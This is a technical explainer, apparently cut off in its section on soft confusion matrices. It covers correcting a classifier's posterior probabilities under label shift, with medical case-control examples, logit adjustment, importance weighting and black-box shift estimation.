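# Correcting a classifier's posterior probabilities when class proportions change between training and deployment

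## What goes wrong when the mix of classes changes

A probabilistic classifier takes a description of a case, such as a patient's symptoms or the pixels of an image, and returns a probability for each class the case might belong to. It learns these probabilities from examples whose classes are already known, so they depend on both what the members of each class look like and how common each class was among the examples. If a hospital then uses the classifier where the classes occur in different proportions, the probabilities will be wrong, even if the members of each class look exactly as they did before. Posterior correction is a simple fix that doesn't require retraining. It multiplies each probability by the factor by which its class has become more or less common, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Most of the difficulty is in getting decent probabilities to start from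 and a decent estimate of the new proportions.

### A classifier trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy people

Medical studies often create this mismatch by design. If a disease affects one person in fifty, a random sample of a few hundred people will contain only a handful of patients. Researchers who run a case-control study therefore recruit fixed numbers of people with and without the disease. In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002), Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker start from such a study, in which half of the training examples have the disease. The trained model is then applied to new people whose true disease rate is unknown.

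Suppose that 80% of people with the disease have a certain symptom, that 10% of healthy people also have it, and that the classifier uses only this symptom. The study includes 500 people with the disease and 500 healthy people. The clinic sees 10,000 people, of whom 2% have the disease.

| | Case-control study | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, with the symptom | 400 | 160 |
| Healthy, with the symptom | 50 | 980 |
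| Ill, without the symptom | 100 | 40 |
| Healthy, without the symptom | 450 | 8,820 |
| Share ill among those with the symptom | 89% | 14% |
| Share ill among those without it | 18% | 0.5% |

The disease still produces the symptom in 80% of those who have it, but the clinic has 49 healthy people for every sick one, while the study had equal numbers. A much larger share of the people with the symptom are therefore healthy. The classifier learned correctly from the study that someone with the symptom has an 89% chance of having the disease, but that figure is badly wrong in the clinic. Averaged over all the clinic's visitors, the classifier's probability of disease is 26%, thirteen times the true rate of 2%.

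A larger study of the same kind would yield 89% again. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* lists this limit as a drawback of case-control studies, which cannot yield absolute probabilities of disease because the cases and controls come from a source population of unknown size. Researchers have to get that size from outside the study.

The same thing happens when modellers start from an ordinary sample and balance the classes, hoping to catch more of the rare one. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) tested this on data from 3,369 premenopausal women with a tumour in or near an ovary, which was malignant in 20% of them. They equalised the classes in the training data by discarding benign cases, duplicating malignant ones, or generating synthetic malignant ones. These methods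 inflated the predicted probabilities of cancer without improving the models' ability to rank patients by risk. On the log-odds scale (the logarithm of the probability divided by its complement), the predictions were too high by 1.32 to 1.50, compared with roughly zero for models trained on the untouched data. The change of mix explains nearly all of this error, because going from one half malignant to one fifth should lower the log-odds by 1.39. If doctors had treated every woman whose predicted risk exceeded 30%, using the balanced models would have been worse than treating nobody, on the study's measure of net benefit.

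In *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026) ran a publicly released model on the electrocardiograms of 45,878 patients at a hospital not involved in its training. The model's mean predicted probability of aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, was 0.40, but only 5.1% of the patients had the condition. The model overestimated all eleven of the individual conditions it covers. It did the same on its own benchmark test set, so the move to a new hospital was not the cause. The outputs look as though the model had learned from balanced classes, whatever the class proportions in its actual training data. Consistent with this, its twelfth output, for structural heart disease of any kind, was nearly right, and close to half of the patients had such a disease. An adjustment computed from the training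 frequencies alone cut the average gap between predicted and observed rates on the benchmark from 0.251 to 0.014.

This matters in medicine, where developers intentionally train many scoring rules on data with more balanced classes than the data the rules are used on, according to Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*.

### Terms and notation

Here $x$ is an input and $y$ is its class. The training data come from the *source* distribution, $p$, and the classifier is used on data from the *target* distribution, $q$. The names come from domain adaptation, which *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) defines as the case where the possible inputs and classes stay the same and only their probabilities change. A hat, as in $\hat p$, marks an estimate.

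The *class prior* is the share of examples that belong to a class, $p(y)$ in the source and $q(y)$ in the target. The *class-conditional distribution* $p(x|y)$ describes how inputs vary within one class; in the invented example it consists of the 80% and the 10%. The *posterior* $p(y|x)$ is the probability of a class given the input, and Bayes' rule ties the three together:

$$p(y|x) = \frac{p(x|y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(x|y')\,p(y')}$$

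Because the prior appears in the formula, the posterior changes when the prior does, even if $p(x|y)$ stays the same. The *class weight* $w(y) = q(y)/p(y)$ is the factor by which a class's proportion changes. From the study to the clinic, it is 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 for the ill and 0.98/0.5 = 1.96 for the healthy.

Most modern classifiers learn by minimising *cross-entropy loss*, or log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the true class. A confident mistake therefore produces a large loss. *Class Probability Matching Using Kernel Methods for Label Shift Adaptation* (Wen, Betken and Hang, 2023) sets out that the true posterior has the lowest expected loss of any predictor, so training pushes a classifier's outputs towards the posterior of the training data. In the invented clinic, the true source posterior has an average loss of 0.40 per person, and the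 true target posterior 0.07. Giving everyone a 2% chance of disease would score 0.10, so a classifier that learned the source posterior perfectly does worse in the clinic than one that ignores the patient. Otabor and colleagues saw the same on real patients using a different measure, the squared error of the probabilities. For all eleven conditions, giving everyone the observed rate would have beaten the model.

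A classifier is *calibrated* if, among inputs to which it gives the same vector of predicted probabilities, the classes occur with those frequencies. This is a weaker condition than predicting the true posterior for each input. As Flores and colleagues point out, a forecaster who predicts the base rate for every input is perfectly calibrated but useless. Calibration also depends on the distribution of the data. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) notes that even the Bayes-optimal classifier for the source distribution, which is calibrated there, needs a correction on the target.

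### Label shift and covariate shift

Posterior correction rests on the *label shift* assumption (also *prior shift*):

$$p(x|y) = q(x|y) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ and } y$$

The class priors may change; the look of each class may not. Wen and colleagues illustrate it with two hospitals in places whose prevention measures differ. The disease is rarer in one than in the other, but it causes the same symptoms in both. The assumption is strong, and it buys a lot. The ratio of the target's joint distribution to the source's collapses to the class weight:

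$$\frac{q(x,y)}{p(x,y)} = \frac{q(x|y)\,q(y)}{p(x|y)\,p(y)} = \frac{q(y)}{p(y)} = w(y)$$

However many pixels or blood values an input contains, the whole difference between source and target comes down to one number per class.

Sampling the training data at random within each class of the target population, or reweighting that population class by class, automatically satisfies the assumption that $p(x|y)$ stays the same. Saerens and colleagues state the condition as choosing training examples only by their class, not by $x$. Actual recruitment can violate this condition. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that case-control studies tend to gather "the sickest of the sick" and the "healthiest of the healthy", so $p(x|y)$ in the study differs from $p(x|y)$ in practice.

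The main alternative to label shift is *covariate shift*, which holds the other conditional fixed, so that $p(y|x) = q(y|x)$, while the distribution of the inputs $p(x)$ changes. If covariate shift holds, the source posterior is already the target posterior, and correcting it makes it less accurate. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia detector trained in August on chest X-rays from the past year, of which 0.1% showed the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients. Under covariate shift, the clinic is seeing more patients with suspicious X-rays, but the probability of pneumonia given a particular X-ray hasn't changed. Under label shift, there is an outbreak, and a suspicious X-ray is more likely to indicate pneumonia than it was in August. The detector's probabilities are then too low in doubtful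 cases, and the real rate may well exceed 5%.

The January X-rays alone cannot show whether label shift or covariate shift occurred. If no mixture of the old classes would reproduce them, that is evidence against label shift. But covariate shift allows any new distribution of inputs, so it fits the unlabelled data whenever label shift does. Choosing between the two therefore requires knowledge of how the data arise.

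The direction of cause and effect is the usual guide to whether $p(x|y)$ stays fixed when $p(y)$ changes. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) argue in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* that the mechanism turning a cause into its effect contains no information about how often the cause occurs, so there is no reason to expect a change in one to come with a change in the other. With handwritten digits, the class causes the input, because a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image. People may start writing more 7s without writing them any differently, in which case $p(y)$ changes and $p(x|y)$ does not. Diagnosis has the same structure, since diseases cause symptoms. The posterior $p(y|x)$ depends on both $p(y)$ and $p(x|y)$, so it can change even when only $p(y)$ does.

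In weather forecasting, the inputs cause the class, since today's atmosphere brings about tomorrow's rain. Flores and colleagues call the idea of label shift "incoherent" in this setting. A wet season has more rainy days because moist, low-pressure air is more frequent, while the physics leading from a given state of the air to rain hasn't changed. If a forecaster applied posterior correction anyway and raised the chance of rain for every atmosphere because rain is now more common, they would count the wet season twice, once through the humidity readings and once through the class weight.

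The choice between assuming label shift and assuming covariate shift does not matter when the input determines the label. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, notes that both assumptions can hold at once in this degenerate case. Every true posterior is then 0 or 1, so multiplying it by a positive weight and rescaling does not change it.

Many real problems fit neither assumption exactly. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that both fail whenever an unobserved variable affects both the input and the class, though label shift may still be a useful approximation. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes the criticism that the two assumptions are insufficient for common adaptation tasks, and analyses a type of shift that covers both.

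Dengue fever gives a fair test of how good an approximation label shift is in medicine. Lu, Li and Evans (2025), in *Assessing generalizability of a dengue classifier across multiple datasets*, took five datasets from different countries in southeast Asia, in which between 16% and 61% of the patients had the disease. They trained a logistic regression on each, using age, white blood cell count and platelet count, and applied it to the others. The raw probabilities tended to be poorly calibrated, particularly where the disease rates differed. Adjusting them to the true rate in the test data, after matching the age ranges, improved the fit in 20 of 28 pairings of training and test data. In the other eight, the adjustment brought no improvement even with the correct rate. Age may be part of the reason. Dengue does not cause a patient's age, and the studies recruited different age groups, so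 the causal argument for a fixed $p(x|y)$ does not apply to age.

### The data and the two estimates

In the standard setting, the user has labelled examples from the source but only unlabelled inputs from the target, and so cannot count the new class proportions directly. Every class that occurs in the target must also occur in the source. Otherwise, $p(y)$ is zero for some class, its weight is undefined, and the classifier has never seen an example of it.

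The unlabelled inputs are more informative than they look. Under label shift, their distribution is a mixture of the familiar class-conditional distributions in new proportions:

$$q(x) = \sum_y q(y)\,p(x|y)$$

In the invented clinic, 11.4% of visitors have the symptom. Since 80% of ill visitors and 10% of healthy visitors have it, only a prevalence of 2% produces that figure. If the symptom were equally common in both groups, every prevalence would produce the same figure, and we could not infer the prevalence from the inputs. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025) states the general requirement that the class-conditional distributions be linearly independent, meaning that no weighted sum of some of them equals another.

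The method needs estimates of the source posterior, $\hat p(y|x)$, and the class weights, $\hat w(y)$. Ordinary training supplies the posterior estimate. The weights can be estimated from the unlabelled inputs or taken from an outside source, such as a disease registry. An error in a weight shifts the predictions for all inputs in the same direction, whereas an error in the posterior may affect only some inputs. The two errors can also be dependent, because some methods estimate the weights from the classifier's own predicted probabilities. A poor posterior estimate then affects the corrected probabilities both directly and through the weights.

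## Correcting the probabilities when the new class proportions are known

Suppose a hospital knows from its records that 5% of its patients have a certain disease. Half of the people in its classifier's training sample had the disease, and the classifier outputs 0.80 for one patient. If 0.80 is the correct probability for the training sample, these three numbers are enough to calculate the patient's probability of disease at the hospital.

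### Deriving the formula

The derivation follows Wen, Betken and Hang (2025), in *Optimal Learning of Kernel Logistic Regression for Complex Classification Scenarios*. It starts from Bayes' rule in the target, where the sum runs over all classes $m$:

$$q(y|x) = \frac{q(y)\,q(x|y)}{\sum_m q(m)\,q(x|m)}$$

Label shift means that $q(x|y) = p(x|y)$, so the source's class-conditional distributions can replace the target's. This is the only step that uses the assumption:

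$$q(y|x) = \frac{q(y)\,p(x|y)}{\sum_m q(m)\,p(x|m)}$$

For an image, $p(x|y)$ is a distribution over every possible arrangement of pixels, which is very hard to estimate. The classifier offers a way round this. Bayes' rule in the source, rearranged, expresses $p(x|y)$ through the source posterior:

$$p(x|y) = \frac{p(y|x)\,p(x)}{p(y)}$$

Substituting this into the previous line gives

$$q(y|x) = \frac{q(y)\,p(y|x)\,p(x)/p(y)}{\sum_m q(m)\,p(m|x)\,p(x)/p(m)}$$

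The factor $p(x)$ appears in every term and cancels. What remains of the priors is the class weight $w(y) = q(y)/p(y)$:

$$q(y|x) = \frac{w(y)\,p(y|x)}{\sum_m w(m)\,p(m|x)}$$

Every class in the target must also occur in the source, because the correction divides by $p(y)$. A class that occurs only in the source causes no problem, because its weight is zero and so is its corrected probability.

The denominator equals $q(x)/p(x)$, the factor by which the input $x$ has become more or less common. Saerens and colleagues obtain the inverse of this ratio by requiring the corrected probabilities to sum to one, so there is no need to estimate $p(x)$ or $q(x)$.

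In the hospital, the class weights are 0.05/0.50 = 0.1 for the ill and 0.95/0.50 = 1.9 for the healthy. The patient's corrected probability is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.80}{0.1 \times 0.80 + 1.9 \times 0.20} = \frac{0.08}{0.46} \approx 0.174$$

Inputs like this patient's are 0.46 times as common at the hospital as in the training sample. The patient's risk is about 17%, which is below the classifier's estimate of 80% but more than three times the hospital's average.

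### Odds, logits and thresholds

With two classes, the correction is easier to see in odds, the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. Dividing the formula for one class by the formula for the other removes the denominator:

$$\frac{q(\text{ill}|x)}{q(\text{healthy}|x)} = \frac{w(\text{ill})}{w(\text{healthy})} \cdot \frac{p(\text{ill}|x)}{p(\text{healthy}|x)}$$

At the hospital, the constant is 0.1/1.9, or 1/19. A probability of 0.80 means odds of 4. Multiplying by the constant gives odds of 4/19, which is a probability of 4/23, or 0.174 as before. With more than two classes, the odds between any two of them are also multiplied by a constant for that pair.

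Flores and colleagues split the multiplication into two steps. The first removes the training prevalence, leaving the score that would be right if the classes were equally common. The second applies the prevalence where the classifier is used. A developer could therefore distribute one balanced score to many hospitals and let each apply its own prevalence.

Neural networks usually compute a raw score for each class, called a *logit*, and then apply the softmax function, which exponentiates the logits and rescales the results to sum to one. Multiplying an exponential by $w(y)$ is the same as adding $\log w(y)$ to its exponent, so we can correct the posteriors by adding the fixed number $\log w(y)$ to each class's logit. Here that number is −2.30 for the ill and +0.64 for the healthy, so the log-odds of disease fall by 2.94 for every patient. In practice, we can add these numbers to the constant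 terms of the network's last layer.

If the hospital only needs a decision, it can keep the original probabilities and raise the threshold from 0.50 to 0.95, because the corrected probability exceeds 0.50 when the original odds exceed 19. The patient with an original probability of 0.80 is below the new threshold, so the most likely diagnosis changes from ill to healthy.

A threshold of 0.50 is right only if both kinds of error are equally bad. If missing a case is nine times as bad as treating a healthy person, doctors should treat anyone whose risk exceeds 10%, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.68 on the uncorrected output. The same patient, whose corrected risk is 0.174, should then receive treatment. Moving the threshold gives the same decisions as correcting the probability, but doctors still need the corrected probability if they want to tell the patient their risk.

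The correction can change a decision only for inputs whose scores lie between the old and new thresholds. If few inputs do, accuracy will improve little, even if the uncorrected probabilities are badly wrong. Saerens and colleagues trained a small neural network on 500 artificial examples from each of two classes, then tested it on sets with other proportions. When one class made up 10% of the test set, correcting with the true proportions raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%. At 40%, the gain was 0.2 percentage points.

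With two classes, the correction never changes the ranking of inputs, because it multiplies all odds by the same positive constant. Measures that depend only on the ranking therefore stay the same, including AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Liu (2026) applied the formula to boosted decision trees on five public datasets in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, and the average AUC was 0.863 both before and after. A good AUC is therefore no evidence that a classifier's probabilities are right for the class proportions in deployment.

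With three or more classes, the correction can change how inputs rank by their probability for a given class. Suppose three classes were equally common in the source and now have weights of 1, 1.9 and 0.1. One input has source posteriors of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and another has 0.4, 0 and 0.6. The first input starts with the higher probability for the first class, but after correction it has 0.34 and the second has 0.87. This happens because the first input's other possible class has become more common, while the second input's has become rare.

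### Logit adjustment for long-tailed data

In a *long-tailed* dataset, a few classes have many examples and most have very few. A classifier can then have high accuracy but do badly on nearly every class. Researchers often measure the *balanced error* instead, which is the average of the classes' error rates. This evaluates the classifier as if all classes were equally common in the target population.

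*Logit adjustment* is posterior correction for this uniform target. With $L$ classes, the weight of a class is $1/(L\,p(y))$. The factor $1/L$ cancels because it is the same for all classes, so the correction subtracts $\log p(y)$ from each logit. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, show that with the true posteriors this gives the smallest possible balanced error. The predicted class is then the one with the largest $p(x|y)$, so the source proportions no longer affect the decision. The basic idea was already standard in work on stratified samples and binary classifiers. Menon and colleagues tested it on modern image networks, along with a version that applies the adjustment during training.

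The training version adds $\log p(y)$ to each logit when computing the loss, but not when predicting. The network's own logits then come to represent the balanced posterior. Applying the output correction as well would correct for the class proportions twice.

| Image dataset | Balanced error, no adjustment | Adjusted after training | Adjusted in the training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, long-tailed | 27.2% | 22.6% | 22.3% |
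| CIFAR-100, long-tailed | 61.6% | 58.2% | 56.1% |
| ImageNet, long-tailed | 53.1% | 49.7% | 48.9% |
| iNaturalist | 38.7% | 34.0% | 33.6% |

Most of the benefit came from the correction after training, which takes almost no computation. Menon and colleagues also tried multiplying $\log p(y)$ by a constant before subtracting it. On CIFAR-10, the best constant lowered the error further, from 22.6% to 19.1%. If the network's outputs had been the true posteriors, no constant could have done better than 1, so this improvement suggests that they were not.

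Whether to use the uniform target depends on the classifier's purpose. An app that identifies plants from photographs will mostly receive photographs of common plants. If its makers want as many correct answers as possible, they should correct to the class proportions among the photographs it receives, which may be close to the training proportions. Logit adjustment would improve the app's accuracy on rare plants but lower its overall accuracy.

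### Retraining on weighted examples

Another way to adapt a classifier is to train it again and multiply the loss on each example by the weight of its class. Under label shift, $w(y)$ is the ratio of the target's joint distribution to the source's, so the weighted source loss has the same expected value as the ordinary target loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_p\big[w(y)\,\ell(y, f(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\ell(y, f(x))\big]$$

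Here $\ell$ is the loss and $f$ is the classifier. If $\ell$ is log loss, the target posterior $q(y|x)$ minimises both sides. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, weighted training and posterior correction therefore give the same probabilities.

Weighting has an advantage when the model is too simple to represent the true posterior. A straight line fitted to a curved boundary must be wrong somewhere, and weighting moves the errors to where they matter less in the target. Posterior correction can only adjust the line that ordinary training found. But weighting requires the original data and retraining for every new set of proportions.

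A more serious problem for deep networks is that the effect of the weights fades as training continues, as Byrd and Lipton (2018) found in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* In their main experiment, they trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 images of each. They tried 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other, each with nine random initialisations, and trained for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data). Early in training, the share of test images that the networks labelled as dogs rose with the weight on dogs, but by the end there was no clear relationship.

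The final networks also largely agreed on individual images. After a majority vote over the nine initialisations, an average of 82% of the weightings gave a test image the same label. Among networks that differed only in their initialisation, the figure was 78%. The vote removes some random disagreement, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they give little sign that a huge change in the weights had a lasting effect.

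The weights might not be expected to matter when the classes are easy to tell apart, since a clear photograph of a cat shows a cat however common dogs are. Byrd and Lipton therefore flipped 5% of the labels in each class. A cat photograph then has a 5% chance of being labelled "dog", so any weight ratio above 19:1 in favour of dogs should make "dog" the better prediction. The weights still had surprisingly little effect, because the networks were flexible enough to fit the wrong labels too.

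Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep reducing its log loss by making its logits larger. The examples closest to the decision boundary then dominate the remaining loss, and the boundary moves towards the position that leaves the widest margin around them. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved for linear models that importance weights affect how fast the boundary approaches this position but don't change the position itself. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain that giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and extra copies don't change where the widest margin is. If the classes overlap and the model cannot separate them, this argument fails and the weights do shift the boundary.

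How much this matters depends on how long training lasts. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. With the more extreme weights, its predictions took over 100 epochs to settle, while fine-tuning usually lasts three or four. Lipton, Wang and Smola had trained their weighted image networks for only 10 epochs, few enough for the weights to help. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network on two digits with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Without weights, it could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it improved on all four more evenly by step 70. So weighting can help if training stops early, but its effect then depends on when training stops as well as on the class proportions.

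Regularising with an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, has a similar drawback, because the class proportions don't determine how strong the penalty should be. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty restored some of the weights' effect, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Discarding examples from one class did change the networks' predictions, but it means losing data.

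Later work has found settings where weighting does last, though the usual class weights are no longer the best ones:

- Wang and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with a loss that falls more slowly for confidently correct predictions. Weighting then had a lasting effect and improved accuracy by up to 9% over weighted cross-entropy. In their theoretical analysis, the weights that work are roughly the cube of the usual ratio. Their results concern accuracy, so they don't show that the outputs are good probabilities.
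- Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, retrained only a network's last layer, which has too few parameters to fit every example. They derived the weight that gives two classes equal error rates, assuming normally distributed features and squared loss. If 20% of examples belong to the rare class and there are five examples per feature, the usual ratio of 4 is too small and the best weight is 7.

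Liu's experiments suggest that flexible tree models can behave similarly. Liu balanced the training classes with SMOTE, which creates synthetic examples of the rare class by interpolating between real ones, then applied posterior correction to undo the balancing. The average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies was 0.090 before the correction and 0.096 after. Liu proposes that the synthetic examples change $p(x|y)$, which would violate label shift. That may be part of the explanation, but duplicating the rare examples, which leaves $p(x|y)$ unchanged, also had a limited effect on the outputs. On the largest dataset, duplication raised the gap from 0.022 to 0.050, while discarding common examples raised it to 0.123. The oversampled models may not have fully learned the balanced proportions, in which case the correction removed a shift that was mostly absent.

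Posterior correction avoids the fading effect of class weights because it is applied to the trained classifier's outputs, but overconfidence from long training can still make its results wrong. At the hospital, an output of 0.9999 becomes 0.998 after correction. If the classifier should have output 0.80, the corrected probability should be 0.174, and no class weights based on the true proportions will recover that value.

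### Preparing for the worst plausible proportions

If the new proportions are unknown, the user can often estimate them from unlabelled target inputs. If there are no such inputs yet, for example when a developer must finalize a classifier before sending it to hospitals, one option is the min-max criterion, which Saerens and colleagues mention as an alternative to estimation. This means choosing the decision rule with the smallest worst-case error across all possible class proportions.

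In the earlier example of a symptom that 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy people have, a doctor could diagnose the disease in everyone with the symptom. This rule is wrong for 20% of the ill and 10% of the healthy, so its overall error is at most 20% at any prevalence. No other rule based on the symptom has a lower worst-case error, unless it makes some diagnoses at random. But the rule does poorly if the disease is rare. At a prevalence of 2%, it is wrong for 10.2% of people, while declaring everyone healthy would be wrong for only 2%.

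A less cautious approach considers only proportions near a best guess. In *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts*, Wei, Narasimhan and colleagues (2023) let the user set how far the proportions may differ from a reference. For a uniform reference, they prove that the best solution is again to correct the posteriors, with the worst allowed proportions in place of $q(y)$. Their method finds those proportions on labelled validation data by repeatedly giving more weight to classes with high loss and correcting the outputs to match. The guarantee weakens as the error in the original posteriors grows, so this approach also needs good probabilities. In *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation*, Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2020) instead train a single classifier to be robust to a broad range of class proportions.

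Flores and colleagues recommend averaging performance over a plausible range of prevalences when comparing medical classifiers, so that one unlikely extreme doesn't determine the result. For an individual patient, the same range gives a range of risks. If the hospital knew only that the prevalence was between 2% and 10%, the patient with an output of 0.80 would have a risk between 7.5% and 31%.

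## Estimating the class weights from a confusion matrix

A hospital that doesn't know how common a disease is among its patients can count how many of them its classifier labels as ill. This count usually differs from the number who are ill, because the classifier misses some ill patients and flags some healthy ones. Labelled source data can be used to estimate how often it makes each mistake, and under label shift these rates are the same in the target data. Black-box shift estimation (BBSE), which Lipton and colleagues developed for modern classifiers, uses the rates to estimate the class proportions from the count. Epidemiologists had used a similar estimator for screening tests since 1966.

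### From predicted classes to class weights

Let $\hat y$ be the class that the classifier predicts for an input. It depends on the true class only through the input, so if $p(x|y)$ stays the same, the error rates do too: $q(\hat y|y) = p(\hat y|y)$. Summing over the true classes gives the share of target inputs that receive each prediction:

$$q(\hat y) = \sum_y p(\hat y|y)\,q(y) = \sum_y p(\hat y, y)\,w(y)$$

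The second step uses $p(\hat y|y) = p(\hat y,y)/p(y)$ and $w(y) = q(y)/p(y)$. In matrix form this is $\mu = Cw$. The entry $C_{ij}$ of the joint confusion matrix is the share of source examples that belong to class $j$ and receive prediction $i$, and $\mu_i$ is the share of target inputs that receive prediction $i$. BBSE estimates $C$ from labelled source data and $\mu$ from unlabelled target inputs, then solves for the weights:

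$$\hat w = \hat C^{-1}\hat\mu$$

The labelled examples should be ones the classifier wasn't trained on, since it would look too accurate on its own training data.

Suppose that half of the source examples are ill, and that the classifier flags 90% of the ill and 20% of the healthy. In the target, it flags 27% of patients. The equations are

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.45 & 0.10\\ 0.05 & 0.40\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}w(\text{ill})\\ w(\text{healthy})\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.27\\ 0.73\end{pmatrix}$$

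and the solution is 0.2 for the ill and 1.8 for the healthy. The target prior is therefore 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. With these weights, posterior correction turns an output of 0.80 into 0.31.

The same equation gives a test for label shift. If $C$ is invertible and $p(x|y)$ hasn't changed, the predicted rates differ between source and target exactly when the class priors do. When Lipton and colleagues removed half of the 5s from one set of handwritten digits, comparing predictions detected the change more reliably than a standard test on the images. They suggest correcting a classifier only when such a test detects a shift.

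### Which classifiers will do

BBSE can estimate the weights even with a very inaccurate classifier. If someone swapped the two labels in the example, the classifier would flag 10% of the ill, 80% of the healthy and 73% of all target patients. It would be wrong about 85% of the source examples, but solving the equations would still give a prevalence of 10%. The classifier doesn't need to be calibrated either, because BBSE measures the error rates instead of deducing them from the predicted probabilities. Correcting the posteriors, however, still requires good probabilities.

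What BBSE does need is an invertible confusion matrix. With two classes, this only means that the classifier flags the ill and the healthy at different rates. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the matrix will be invertible if each prediction is more common for its own class than for any other. That is enough with two or three classes, but not with four. Consider these rates of each prediction within each class:

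| Prediction | Class A | Class B | Class C | Class D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| B | 25% | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| C | 10% | 25% | 40% | 25% |
| D | 25% | 10% | 25% | 40% |

The classifier predicts each class most often when that class is the true one. But it would make each prediction 25% of the time on a target made up equally of A and C, and also on one made up equally of B and D. No amount of data would distinguish these two targets using the predictions alone, so it is worth checking the matrix itself.

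### Impossible and unstable estimates

With two classes, the solution for the target prior is

$$\hat q(\text{ill}) = \frac{\text{share flagged} - \text{false-positive rate}}{\text{sensitivity} - \text{false-positive rate}}$$

where the sensitivity is the share of ill people whom the classifier flags. If it had flagged only 18% of the target patients in the example, the estimated prior would be (0.18 − 0.20)/0.70, or about −3%. Chance could easily produce this in a small sample. If all of 500 target patients were healthy, the share flagged would have a standard error of 1.8 percentage points around 20%. With 50,000 patients, chance in the target sample would be a very unlikely explanation. Either the estimate of the false-positive rate is wrong or label shift doesn't hold.

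Lipton and colleagues replace negative weights with zero, because a negative weight in training would reward a network for its mistakes. In posterior correction, however, a zero weight for the disease class gives every patient a zero probability of disease, however strong their symptoms. A negative estimate usually supports only the weaker conclusion that the disease is rare.

A plausible estimate doesn't confirm label shift. BBSE has as many equations as unknowns, so it can match the predicted rates exactly even if $p(x|y)$ has changed. To check for label shift, Lipton and colleagues propose weighting the source inputs by $\hat w$ and testing whether their distribution then matches that of the target inputs.

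Even when the assumption holds, the estimate can be unstable because the formula divides by the difference between the sensitivity and the false-positive rate. In the example this difference is 0.70, so an error of 0.01 in the share flagged moves the estimated prior by 0.014. If the sensitivity were 0.55 and the false-positive rate 0.45, the same error would move it by 0.1. Measuring a share near one half with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 2,500 target patients. Estimating the prior with the same standard error using the weaker classifier would take about 250,000, even if its error rates were known exactly.

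With more classes, the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix, $\sigma_{\min}$, plays a similar role to this difference. It is the smallest factor by which the matrix can scale the length of a vector. If it is small, very different weights can produce almost the same predicted rates. It is about 0.35 for the better classifier above and 0.05 for the weaker one. Lipton and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

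$$\|\hat w - w\|^2 \le \frac{c}{\sigma_{\min}^2}\left(\frac{\|w\|^2\log n}{n} + \frac{k\log m}{m}\right)$$

for $n$ labelled source examples, $m$ unlabelled target inputs, $k$ classes and a constant $c$, provided that $n$ exceeds $80\log n/\sigma_{\min}^2$. (Their theorem calls $\sigma_{\min}$ an eigenvalue, but the proof needs the singular value.) Halving $\sigma_{\min}$ means that both samples must be roughly four times as large to give the same bound. A large shift also makes estimation harder, because it increases $\|w\|$.

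The bound is too loose to serve as an error bar. With the proof's value of $c = 80$, the bound on the error in the weight vector is 1.8 for the better classifier and 10,000 examples from each distribution. The true weights are 0.2 and 1.8, and the typical error would be about 0.03.

Even with a perfect classifier, a rare class makes the weights hard to estimate, because $\sigma_{\min}$ equals the prior of the rarest source class. Lipton and colleagues therefore recommend balanced training data if the developer can choose. They also suggest choosing the classifier with the largest $\sigma_{\min}$, which can be computed without target data.

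### Hard and soft confusion matrices

The matrices so far are *hard*: they count only the most probable class for each input. If a class is rare in the source, the classifier may never predict it, in which case its row of the matrix is all zeros and the matrix isn't invertible. A *soft* confusion matrix averages the predicted probabilities instead:

$$C_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_p\big[\hat p(i|x)\,\mathbf{1}\{y=j\}\big], \qquad \mu_i = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\hat p(i|x)\big]$$

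The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{y=j\}$ is 1 for examples of class $j$ and 0 for all others.

Suppose 5% of the source examples are ill and no output exceeds 0.50, so the classifier never flags anyone. Its average output is 0.24 for the ill and 0.04 for the healthy. If its average output in the target is 0.08, the prevalence there must be (0.08 − 0.04)/(0.24 − 0.04), or 20%. The outputs don't have to be calibrated, because BBSE compares measured averages.

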